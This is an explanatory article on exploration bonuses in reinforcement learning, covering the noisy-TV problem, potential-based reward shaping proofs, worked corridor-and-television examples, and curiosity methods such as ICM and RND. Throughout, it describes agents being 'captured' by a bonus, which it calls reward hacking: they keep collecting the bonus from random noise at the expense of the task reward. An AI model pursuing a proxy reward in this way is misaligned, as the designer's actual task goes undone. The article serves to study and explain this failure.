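# Curiosity and Novelty Bonuses That Capture Learning Agents, Including the Noisy-TV Problem

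## What exploration bonuses are and what it means for one to capture an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many tasks give reward only rarely, so designers often add an internal reward, called an exploration bonus or intrinsic reward, for encountering things that are new or hard to predict. The bonus rewards the agent for exploring before it has found anything useful, but it can also capture the agent by keeping it in one place. In the standard example, the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for surprise finds a television showing random images and stays in front of it, neglecting its task.

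### The learning loop

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) describes the usual formal setup. At each discrete time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, such as the agent's position in a maze, and the agent takes an action a_t, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state s_{t+1} and returns a number, the reward r_t. The agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation is its policy. Training is often divided into episodes, each a single attempt after which the agent starts over.

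The extrinsic reward is the reward that stands for the task the designer wants done: points in a game, say, or 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 for everything else. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards:

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that lies twenty steps ahead adds about 0.82 to the return when γ = 0.99, but only about 0.12 when γ = 0.9. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Only the reward specifies the task, so the agent also learns to pursue whatever a designer adds to the reward.

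Because the agent has to gather its own data, it must choose between exploiting what it already knows and exploring what it doesn't. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) describes RiverSwim, a small test environment that shows this conflict. Six states lie along a river that flows to the left. Going left in the first state earns a reward of 5, going right in the last state earns 10,000, and no other action earns anything. An agent that settles for the small reward collects 1,000 per episode but never learns about the large one, because reaching it takes many consecutive steps against the current with no reward along the way.

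### Why sparse rewards defeat trial and error

The problem is worse when there is no small reward to settle for. In a maze with N junctions in a row, each junction might have one corridor that leads onward and one that ends the attempt, with a reward only at the exit. An agent that has never reached the exit has received no reward, so every policy it has tried looks equally good and it can only guess at each junction. Its chance of getting through is 2^−N per attempt, which is one in 1,024 for ten junctions, about one in a million for twenty, and about one in a billion for thirty.

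The same arithmetic applies to the standard test problems. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) works it out for a chain of states that gives a reward only at the last state, and argues that the chain, though simple, represents sparse-reward problems well. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) derives the same growth rate, 2^N, for agents that explore only by randomly perturbing their actions. The paper calls this "dithering" and notes that it is the most widely used exploration method in the field. The most common form is the epsilon-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best so far. The rule helps little when no action has yet looked better than any other.

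Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran a version of the maze with deep neural networks. Their agent started in the first of nine rooms in a simulated 3D building and received +1 for reaching a goal in the farthest room, and nothing otherwise. Trained on that reward alone, it never found the goal. With an exploration bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The paper's curves generally average only three runs, but a difference this large does not take many runs to detect.

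### The composite reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, write the combination in its simplest form:

r_t = e_t + i_t

Here e_t is the extrinsic reward and i_t is the exploration bonus for the same step. Most implementations weight the bonus. In preliminary tests on five Atari games, the *Large-Scale Study* used untuned weights of 1 for the game score and 0.01 for the bonus, and the bonus improved performance in four of the games. The weight matters because the agent maximises the return from the sum, so the bonus, once weighted, counts the same as an equal amount of task reward.

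Two kinds of bonus are most common in the literature. A prediction-error bonus is proportional to the error of a forward model, a learned model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. A count-based bonus is larger for states the agent has visited less often, for instance 1/√n for a state visited n times.

In both cases the designer expects the bonus to shrink as the agent gains experience. A corridor that earns a large bonus on the first visit should earn almost none on the hundredth, and by then the agent should have moved on and, ideally, found the task reward. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, observed this in the Atari game Bowling. Without a bonus, the policy tended to fixate on one throw that knocked down six pins per frame. With a prediction-error bonus, the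 forward model soon learned to predict that outcome, so the throw stopped earning a bonus and the agent tried other release points.

### From curious controllers to the noisy TV

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the prediction-error bonus in 1990. His system had a controller that chose actions and a "world model" that predicted what would happen next. The controller received a reward whenever the world model was wrong. Because the model learns from its mistakes, the reward for any given situation should eventually disappear. Schmidhuber described the controller as then getting "bored" and moving on to things the model cannot yet predict.

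A year later, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, observed that in an environment with some randomness, such a controller will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", because the model keeps making errors there and the errors keep earning reward. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, traced this flaw to the first design's optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. He added that a predictor with too little computing power can also keep failing at something perfectly regular. The 1991 system rewarded improvement in the predictions instead of error. It also added this curiosity reward to the external reward, which makes it an early instance of the composite reward, although a recent survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), credits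 a 2004 paper by Andrew Barto and colleagues with bringing intrinsic motivation into the reward.

These early systems ran in very small environments; the 1991 experiment had 100 states. Deep neural networks made it possible to try the idea on raw images. In 2015 Stadie and colleagues tested it on fourteen Atari games, which have too many possible screens for a table of visit counts to be practical. They trained a forward model on a compressed encoding of the screen and gave the agent a bonus based on the model's error, divided by the time elapsed so that the bonus would fade. Deepak Pathak and colleagues followed with *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which was motivated by the many real settings where the task reward is extremely sparse or missing. In 2018 the *Large-Scale Study* trained agents in 54 environments on the bonus alone. Later that year, agents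 trained with random network distillation (RND), a bonus equal to the error of one network in copying a fixed random network, scored above the human average on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards lie hundreds of steps apart. According to RND's inventors, no earlier method had done as well without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, imagined an agent "sitting in front of a screen full of white noise", taking in data that are unpredictable and of no interest. The *Large-Scale Study* later described "a common thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem" and carried it out by putting a television in a nine-room maze. Later work, including *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), usually cites the 2018 papers for the problem, although the word "common"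 suggests that the phrase was already in use. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told the news site Quartz that the static on a television is so random that a curious agent could never predict what comes next, and so might watch forever. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) calls this the "couch-potato" issue and credits that name to Nikolay Savinov and colleagues, but the name is less widely used.

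The noisy-TV problem has two versions: one where the television is just on, and one where the agent has the remote control. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a television with a limited number of channels, where each press of the remote switches to a random one. After a while the agent has seen every show but still can't predict which will come next, so it keeps receiving a bonus for surprise even though nothing on the screen is new. The version with a remote remains a standard test. *CIG* (2026) builds it into several simulated environments, where the agent fully controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

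### What counts as capture

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) use "reward hacking" for cases in which an agent converges on behaviour that maximises the composite reward to the detriment of the real one. Capture is reward hacking in which the added reward is an exploration bonus, and the agent keeps collecting that bonus at the expense of the task reward. In the noisy-TV problem, a source of randomness captures the agent because it never becomes predictable and so keeps generating the bonus.

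The definition needs both parts because a bonus is meant to take up some of the agent's time, so time spent on it is not a fault in itself. Lidayan and colleagues make this point with a measure they call the value of information, which is how much the agent's knowledge so far raises the return it could expect by acting on that knowledge optimally. Searching a new part of a maze has positive value even if the agent finds nothing, because it leaves less of the maze to search. Watching a noisy television also adds to the agent's record of the world, but it has zero value if none of that information can help the agent earn reward. A prediction-error bonus rewards both activities.

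Capture also requires a task reward for the agent to lose. Quartz reported that agents in the 2018 experiments sometimes died on purpose just to see the Game Over screen. However, many of those agents were trained on the bonus alone, and so were not neglecting anything they had been trained to do. Such behaviour indicates what a bonus attracts an agent to, but it is weaker evidence about whether the bonus would outweigh a competing task reward.

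Capture is easy to confuse with exploring for too long. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that persistent bonuses can send an agent back over ground it already understands, delaying its convergence on high reward, and may also bias the trained policy away from the optimal one. That bias is capture, and more training may only entrench it, whereas more training does overcome the delay if the bonus eventually shrinks. Researchers cannot always distinguish the two in a short experiment. In the 2018 television maze, learning slowed drastically, but some agents came to collect the task reward consistently when they ran for long enough, so those agents are better described as delayed than captured.

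An agent that never finds the task reward can also look captured, because the score is zero either way. The reward-only agent in the nine-room maze scored nothing, even though it had no bonus to capture it. One useful check is to remove the source of the bonus, for instance by switching the television off, and see whether the task return rises. Another is to look at what the agent does after it has found the goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) did this in a grid of rooms, one of which contained noise that the agent could not influence. An agent with an RND bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-directed learner called SGCRL. This continued after it had discovered the goal, so failure to find the reward cannot explain it. The noise lowered the success rate by only about 11% for the agent with the bonus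 and about 8% for SGCRL. Capture can therefore be partial, with an agent losing some of its time to a bonus while still doing most of its task.

The first question is when a bonus displaces the task. A theorem from 1999 identifies a form of added reward that leaves the best policies unchanged, but ordinary novelty bonuses do not have that form, so whether they displace the task depends on the size of the bonus, how long it lasts, and how much reward the task itself offers. The second question is whether the agent keeps exploring after exploration stops helping with the task. Designers introduce exploration as an instrumental aim, pursued for what it brings. An agent that kept exploring after it stopped helping, and perhaps even after the bonus was gone, would be treating exploration as a final end, pursued for its own sake.

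## Why a novelty bonus can change which behaviour is best

Exploration bonuses are a kind of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to a task to guide a learning agent. Shaping can instead lead the agent to learn unwanted behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm on an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

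Klassen reduces the problem to a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. An agent that shuttles back and forth gains 1 every two steps, and if it never stops, its total eventually exceeds the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step in the wrong direction fixes this. A step forward and a step back then total −2, as they did before the designer added anything.

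### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s':

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The designer may choose any potential. In the bicycle example, it rises by 3 with each position. The theorem shows that adding a reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged in every environment. It also shows that for any reward without this form, there is an environment in which adding it makes the wrong policy optimal.

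The first half follows from adding up the shaping rewards along the agent's path. If the agent passes through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s_1) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to the potential of every state in between, so the sum "telescopes". After T steps all that remains is

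γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that if the agent continues for ever, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s_0). The agent does not choose where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. The paper compares this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed to get from one place to another doesn't depend on the route.

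The same result holds for single actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest expected return an agent can get if it takes action a in state s. Klassen derives that shaping changes this value to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. A similar identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task. This is useful in practice because learners seldom reach the exact optimum.

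If an episode stops after N steps, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. The usual remedy, from a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ, is to set the potential to zero at the last step, as Forbes, Gupta and colleagues describe in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

### Why no other form is safe everywhere

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves the second half of the theorem for games with several players, using a construction modelled on the 1999 proof. With one player, the construction needs only three states, A, B and C. The agent can go from A to C directly or through B, and once it reaches C it stays there and receives no more reward.

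Suppose the detour earns Δ more added reward than the direct route, after discounting, and the task gives a reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour. The direct route is then better by Δ/2 on task reward alone, but the detour is better by Δ/2 once the added reward is included. For instance, if the only bonus is 0.2 for entering B, it reverses the agent's choice in a task that gives 0.1 for going straight to C. If the added reward is larger on the direct route, the same construction works with the routes swapped.

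It remains to see why a reward without the potential form must favour one of the routes somewhere. If the two routes always earned the same, the added reward would satisfy

F(A, C) = F(A, B) + γF(B, C)

If we define the potential of each state as Φ(s) = −F(s, C), rearranging the equation gives F(A, B) = γΦ(B) − Φ(A), which is the potential form. So an added reward either has this form or gives different amounts for two routes between the same states. In the second case, someone can construct a task where that difference changes which behaviour is best.

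The proof depends on being free to choose the environment, and later papers examine how much freedom it needs. According to Jenner and colleagues, the original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so any state might follow any other. They prove the same conclusion for a designer who has some knowledge, for example that the agent moves on a grid and cannot jump across it, but does not know where the walls are. However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies in one particular task, and that set is wider than potential-based shaping. A bonus without the potential form may therefore be harmless in a given task, but this is not guaranteed, so the designer has to compare the size of the bonus with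 the task's own rewards.

### What a novelty bonus lacks

An ordinary novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching somewhere new but does not penalise it for leaving, so the bonus from a round trip adds up to a positive total. Without discounting, a potential-based reward adds up to zero over any round trip, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Like the novelty bonus, the reward in the bicycle experiment had no penalty for going the other way.

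A novelty bonus also depends on the agent's history. Under a count-based bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, entering a room earns 1 on the first visit and 0.5 on the fourth, even though the move between states is the same. A potential Φ defined on states assigns that move one fixed reward, so no choice of Φ can reproduce the bonus. Prediction-error bonuses also depend on history, because the error depends on what the model has learned so far. Forbes and colleagues observe that almost none of the intrinsic rewards in the literature can be written as a function of a single transition. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers a fixed shaping signal, whereas novelty diminishes during training.

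Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can vary with the time step without changing which behaviour is best, provided that the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential credited when it arrived. The terms then cancel as before. Forbes and colleagues extend the idea to potentials defined over the agent's whole history. The standard novelty bonus can change which behaviour is best because it is never subtracted afterwards.

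### A goal and a television

The size of the problem is easy to work out in a small example. An agent with γ = 0.99 stands in a corridor. A goal three steps away pays 1, once, and ends the attempt. The reward arrives on the third step, so two factors of γ apply to it, and at the start it is worth 0.99² = 0.9801. The agent can instead turn to a television that pays a bonus of b on every step for as long as the agent watches. Watching for ever is worth

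b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ) = 100b

Watching the television becomes the best behaviour once 100b exceeds 0.9801, or b exceeds about 0.0098, so a bonus of one hundredth of the task reward is enough.

If the bonus b is constant, watching the television for a while and then leaving for the goal is never better than both watching forever and leaving at once. Suppose the goal is also three steps away from the television. One more step of watching earns b and delays the goal by a step, which reduces the goal's discounted value by 1% of 0.9801, or again about 0.0098. If b is larger than that, the agent should watch for another step, and it then faces the same choice, so the optimal policy never leaves. If b is smaller, the optimal policy goes to the goal at once. If the bonus fades, as count-based bonuses do, the agent should watch while the bonus is above 0.0098 per step and leave when it falls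 below that, so the bonus delays the agent without capturing it.

A higher discount factor lowers the bonus size at which collecting the novelty bonus becomes better than reaching the goal. This is because it greatly increases the value of a bonus that never stops, but only slightly increases the value of a distant goal.

| Discount factor γ | Value of the goal | Value of the television | Bonus at which the television wins |
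|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 10b | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 100b | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 1,000b | 0.0010 |

Designers raise γ so that an agent will work towards distant rewards, and they are most likely to add a bonus in those same tasks. A small weight on the bonus may not be safe either. Burda, Edwards and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their Atari tests. In the corridor, with that weight, γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1, a television with an unweighted bonus of 1 per step would be just above the threshold.

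Now let the designer pay for the television as a potential difference. Give the television a potential of 1 and everything else a potential of 0. Turning to the television earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Each further step in front of it earns 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01. The discounted total of all those small charges is

−0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + …) = −0.01 × 99 = −0.99

This cancels the reward for arriving, so entering and staying forever is worth zero. Leaving early is also worth zero, because the agent then loses the rest of the potential at once. A potential of 1,000 would give the same result. The television still attracts the agent at first, because turning to it gives an immediate reward, but the goal is better by 0.9801, as it was without shaping.

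If episodes stop after 100 steps and the designer forgets to reset the potential at the end, an agent that finishes in front of the television keeps 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its potential. With a potential of 3, that is 1.10, which is more than the goal is worth.

The agent is optimal and fully informed in both versions of the example, so its capture by the ordinary bonus is not a failure to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) also studies optimal policies directly, to separate what a bonus favours from the difficulty of learning. Its agent chooses between two permanent modes of a machine. In one, the agent learns at the start whether an alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. In the other, it does not get this answer, but the display keeps showing random digits and colours. If the agent is rewarded only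 for surprise, every optimal policy chooses the random display, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. This is not a case of capture, because the machine has no task reward, but it does show that the fault lies in the reward, so better training cannot remove it.

### Why designers accept the distortion

If potential-based shaping is safe and novelty bonuses are not, it may seem strange that anyone uses novelty bonuses. Kakade and Dayan (2000), in *Dopamine Bonuses*, offer an explanation. Their subject was the brain. Dopamine cells appear to signal the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, but they also respond to new stimuli that predict no reward. Kakade and Dayan suggested that the signal includes bonuses as well, and they compared two kinds. With v(t) as the current estimate of future reward at time t, the ordinary prediction error for reward is

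δ(t) = r(t) + v(t+1) − v(t)

A novelty bonus adds a term n(t) to the reward, which depends on how unfamiliar the current state is. A shaping bonus adds φ(t+1) − φ(t), the change in potential from one state to the next. These formulas leave out discounting. Over a whole trial the shaping terms cancel but the novelty terms do not, so only the novelty bonus distorts the reward function.

Kakade and Dayan regard the distortion as useful. By changing the optimal policy, a novelty bonus makes the agent plan its exploration and carry it out even when that means giving up rewards it already knows how to get. An agent might, for example, cross several familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one. But they add that bonuses can be "dangerous for exactly the same reason", and mention reports of agents that searched too much. In a longer paper, *Dopamine* (2002), they write that novelty bonuses can harm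 behaviour if they do not fall to zero quickly enough.

An experiment by Forbes and colleagues measures both effects. Their agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world that gave a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The bonus was 0.005/n, where n counted visits to a position within the current episode. Because the count restarted with each episode, the bonus never faded during training. Agents with the bonus settled on a solution after about 1.5 million training steps, and agents without it after about 2.9 million. However, the solution found with the bonus was slightly worse, taking 37.3 steps per episode instead of 35.9. In two further settings with a larger bonus and a higher discount factor, only agents with the bonus learned the task, though their route to the goal was somewhat indirect.

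The distinction fits the neural recordings only loosely. Some dopamine cells respond to a new stimulus with a burst of activity followed by a dip, and the burst and dip could cancel out, as a shaping bonus does. In other cases the burst comes without a dip, and Kakade and Dayan modelled those with a novelty bonus. They presented these as possible interpretations that the data at the time could not settle.

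### Shaping as a starting estimate

Kakade and Dayan also simulated what happens to each bonus as the learner gains experience. The shaping bonus was as large on trial 25 as on trial 1, but by then it produced no prediction error, because the learner's estimates had adjusted to offset it. They noted that a fixed shaping bonus can be seen as a choice of initial values.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves this for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

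Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Wiewiora compares two learners. The first starts from a table of estimates and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s') − Φ(s) at every step. The second receives no shaping reward, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experiences, the two learners change their estimates by exactly the same amounts. On the first update, the first learner gets γΦ(s') − Φ(s) as part of its reward, and the second gets the same quantity from its estimates, which are higher by Φ(s') for the next state and by Φ(s) for the current one. If the changes have been equal so far, the estimates still differ by Φ(s) in each state, so the next changes are equal too.

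The two learners' estimates therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing actions, such as the greedy rule (which takes the action with the highest estimate) and the epsilon-greedy rule, depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners behave identically under any such rule.

A potential-based bonus can aid exploration temporarily, because it has the same effect as an optimistic first guess, which experience corrects. Consider two agents in front of the television, both with γ = 0.99. The first agent receives nothing for watching but starts with an estimate of 2 for continuing to watch. Each step of watching lowers that estimate a little towards zero, so the agent eventually stops. The second agent receives a novelty bonus of 0.02 on every step, so watching for ever is worth 2 to it. Its estimate settles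 at 2 and it keeps watching, even though both agents may find the television equally attractive at first.

The equivalence holds for a fixed potential and a table of estimates. Wiewiora leaves open whether shaping offers something extra when the states are continuous. Forbes and colleagues report a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that shaping with a potential that changes over time cannot be reduced to a choice of initial values.

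### Optimal policies and finite training

The 1999 theorem covers which policies are optimal, but not what an agent will have learned after a given amount of training. A poor potential can waste much of that training. Suppose the agent that starts with an estimate of 2 for watching television already knows that leaving for the goal is worth 0.98. With a learning rate α of 0.1, each step of watching lowers its estimate by 0.1%. The optimal policy never watches, but a greedy agent would watch for about 710 steps before its estimate fell below 0.98 and it left.

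Wiewiora also notes that in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, initial estimates that are too low may make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic initial estimates and no randomness in the environment, this time grows only polynomially. Shaping amounts to setting these estimates, so the choice of potential can make a similar difference.

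The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. The shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere, and the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. These values are what the agent is trying to learn, so the designer has to approximate them. Klassen explains that in one of the 1999 paper's grid-world tests, each move succeeded 80% of the time, and the potential was minus a rough estimate of the moves remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. The gain does not always carry over to harder problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal benefits in convergence speed on a humanoid robot, although the shaping terms were easier to tune because they were much less sensitive to scale than ordinary reward terms.

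Agents trained with potential-based shaping can also fail to learn the task within the training available. Forbes and colleagues converted their count bonus into a form that provably preserves the optimal policies by subtracting the accumulated bonus at the end of each episode. In the two harder settings of the key-and-door task, agents trained with the simplest version of this conversion still used about 635 of the 640 steps allowed, so they hardly ever reached the goal. The researchers had warned that a large deduction at the end could teach an agent to avoid states where episodes end, including the goal.

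The gap between optimal and learned behaviour can also help the designer. In the corridor, a television that gives a bonus of 0.02 per step makes watching optimal, but an agent that happens to find the goal first and rarely tries anything else may never discover this. Whether a bonus that changes the optimal policy also changes what an agent does depends on how easily the agent finds the source of the bonus and how long that source keeps providing it.

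## Prediction-error bonuses and the pull of randomness

How long a source keeps producing bonuses depends on how the designer computes them and, for prediction-error bonuses, on what the forward model can learn.

### One step of the algorithm

The method that Stadie and colleagues tested on Atari games in 2015 has the structure that most later versions share. Each step runs as follows:

1. An encoder φ turns the current observation s_t into a shorter list of numbers, φ(s_t).
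2. The agent takes an action a_t. From φ(s_t) and a_t, the forward model f predicts the encoding of the next observation.
3. The agent observes s_{t+1}, and the encoder computes the actual encoding, φ(s_{t+1}).
4. The agent receives a bonus equal to the squared distance between the two, ‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖².
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy using the task reward plus the weighted bonus, and trains the forward model on what the agent has just seen.

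The bonus for a familiar transition may not fall at once. Stadie and colleagues retrained their model only once every 50,000 observations, so between updates the agent could repeat a transition many times without reducing the prediction error.

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) treats training the policy and the forward model as one problem, in which the policy maximises the model's prediction error and the model minimises it. As long as training can reduce the error, the agent has to go elsewhere to find more.

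Some forward models give a probability for every possible outcome instead of a single prediction. The bonus is then the surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the bonus is 0 for an outcome with probability 1, 0.69 for probability 0.5, and 4.6 for probability 0.01. Burda and colleagues' *Large-Scale Study* explains that squared error is a special case, corresponding to the surprisal of a model whose probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction.

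Raw errors differ in size from game to game and shrink during training, so designers rescale them, and the method they choose affects how large a bonus the agent gets from a noisy television. Stadie and colleagues divided each error by the largest error so far and by the elapsed time. Dividing by time shrinks even the television's bonus, but it also leaves very little bonus for a room the agent discovers late. In both of their 2018 papers, Burda and colleagues instead divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its return. This keeps the bonus on a steady scale, so as the errors on learnable things shrink, the same amount of noise can produce a larger bonus than before.

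### What the model should predict

The simplest choice is to skip the encoder and predict the next image pixel by pixel. When Stadie and colleagues tried this, the bonus was nearly the same at most time steps, so it gave the agent little guidance. Burda and colleagues suggest that small, irrelevant details may dominate the error. For example, if a key covering 50 pixels appears for the first time in an 84-by-84 image, where each pixel's brightness is between 0 and 1, the key can add at most 50 to the squared error. An error of 0.1 on each of the other 7,006 pixels adds about 70.

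Burda and colleagues list three properties of a good encoding. It should be compact, so that the forward model has less to predict. It should be sufficient, keeping everything important. It should also be stable, because an encoding that changes during training changes the bonus even when the agent has learned nothing new. None of the four encodings they compared clearly has all three properties.

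| Encoding | Source of the encoding | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | The image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | A network with fixed random weights | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder features | A network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features | A network that learns to infer the agent's action | Yes | Maybe | No |

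Random features come from an untrained network, which usually still gives different outputs for different images. The network stays fixed, so the forward model benefits from a target that doesn't change. Random features did nearly as well as inverse-dynamics features on Atari games. Autoencoder features come from a network trained to reproduce an image from a much shorter description. Stadie and colleagues used an autoencoder whose narrowest layer had 128 units. An autoencoder learns to keep whatever helps it reproduce the image, whether or not it matters to the agent, so its features can still contain noise.

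### Inverse-dynamics curiosity

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak and colleagues designed their features to remove that noise. They imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The position of each leaf is hard to predict, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it. The paper argues that an encoding should represent only what the agent controls and what can affect it outside its control, such as a vehicle with another driver.

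To learn such an encoding, they trained the encoder together with an inverse model g, which looks at two successive observations and guesses the action that came between them:

â_t = g(φ(s_t), φ(s_{t+1}))

The forward model then predicts the next encoding, and the bonus is the squared error of that prediction times a scaling factor. Pathak and colleagues named the combination the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM).

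According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), only the inverse model's loss trains the ICM encoder. This is useful because an encoder trained only on the forward model's loss could make its outputs predictable by giving every observation the same encoding. The forward model would then predict perfectly, so the bonus would be zero everywhere.

If the agent turns left, the tree trunk and the horizon shift right in the image, and the inverse model can infer the turn from that shift. The fluttering of the leaves doesn't help it infer the action, so training does not push the encoder to represent the fluttering. Any motion the encoder omits cannot add to the forward model's error.

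Pathak and colleagues tested this by replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while a pixel-predicting agent struggled. However, the noise was present everywhere, and the agent's actions could not change it. The noise could obscure the useful part of the bonus, but unlike a noisy TV, it could not attract the agent to any particular place or action.

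The filter can also remove too much. A model can infer whether a driver steered left without representing an oncoming lorry, even though the lorry can affect the driver. Training on the inverse task therefore does not ensure that the encoding keeps everything Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep, which is why Burda and colleagues rate these features as "maybe" sufficient.

### Noise that the agent triggers

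Jarrett and colleagues distinguish noise by what it depends on. Noise can be the same everywhere, like static over the whole view. It can also depend on the state, such as an object that moves randomly through one part of the environment, or on the action, such as random pixels that appear only when the agent triggers them. They note that inverse-dynamics features can learn to filter out purely random noise but may fail to do so when the noise depends on the action.

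Suppose a television has 30 channels and a remote control, and each press of the button selects a channel at random. The inverse model has to distinguish pressing the button from doing nothing. The encoder processes one image at a time, so the inverse model can detect a change of channel only if the two channels have different encodings.

If the encoder sorted the channels into two groups of 15 and gave each group a single encoding, half of all presses would land in the same group and leave the encoding unchanged. If all 30 channels have different encodings, this happens only when the press selects the channel that was already on, which is one time in 30. Learning to recognise the action therefore pushes the encoder to keep the channels distinct. The forward model cannot predict which channel comes next, so the agent earns a bonus with each press, and the training that removed the leaves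 helps to maintain that bonus.

Burda and colleagues point out that an agent whose own actions produce randomness can reward itself without making any actual progress. In their maze, the agent could change the channel on a television with a remote, which slowed learning both for agents with inverse-dynamics features and for those with random features.

### Why randomness keeps paying

Prediction errors reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks with experience, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and does not shrink. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* attributes the noisy-TV problem to a bonus that does not distinguish between the two.

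For surprisal, the two parts separate exactly. Let p be the true probabilities of the outcomes and q the model's probabilities. The expected bonus is

E[−log q] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and is zero only when the model is perfect. Training shrinks D but cannot change H, the entropy of the outcome, −Σ p log p, which depends only on the world. Jarrett and colleagues write that the bonus converges to this entropy even with infinite experience. The bonus disappears if the outcome is certain, because the entropy is then zero, but otherwise the agent keeps receiving it.

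With 30 equally likely channels, the entropy is ln 30, or about 3.4 nats. A perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/30, so whichever one appears has a surprisal of 3.4, and the agent receives that amount as a bonus every time the television switches channels.

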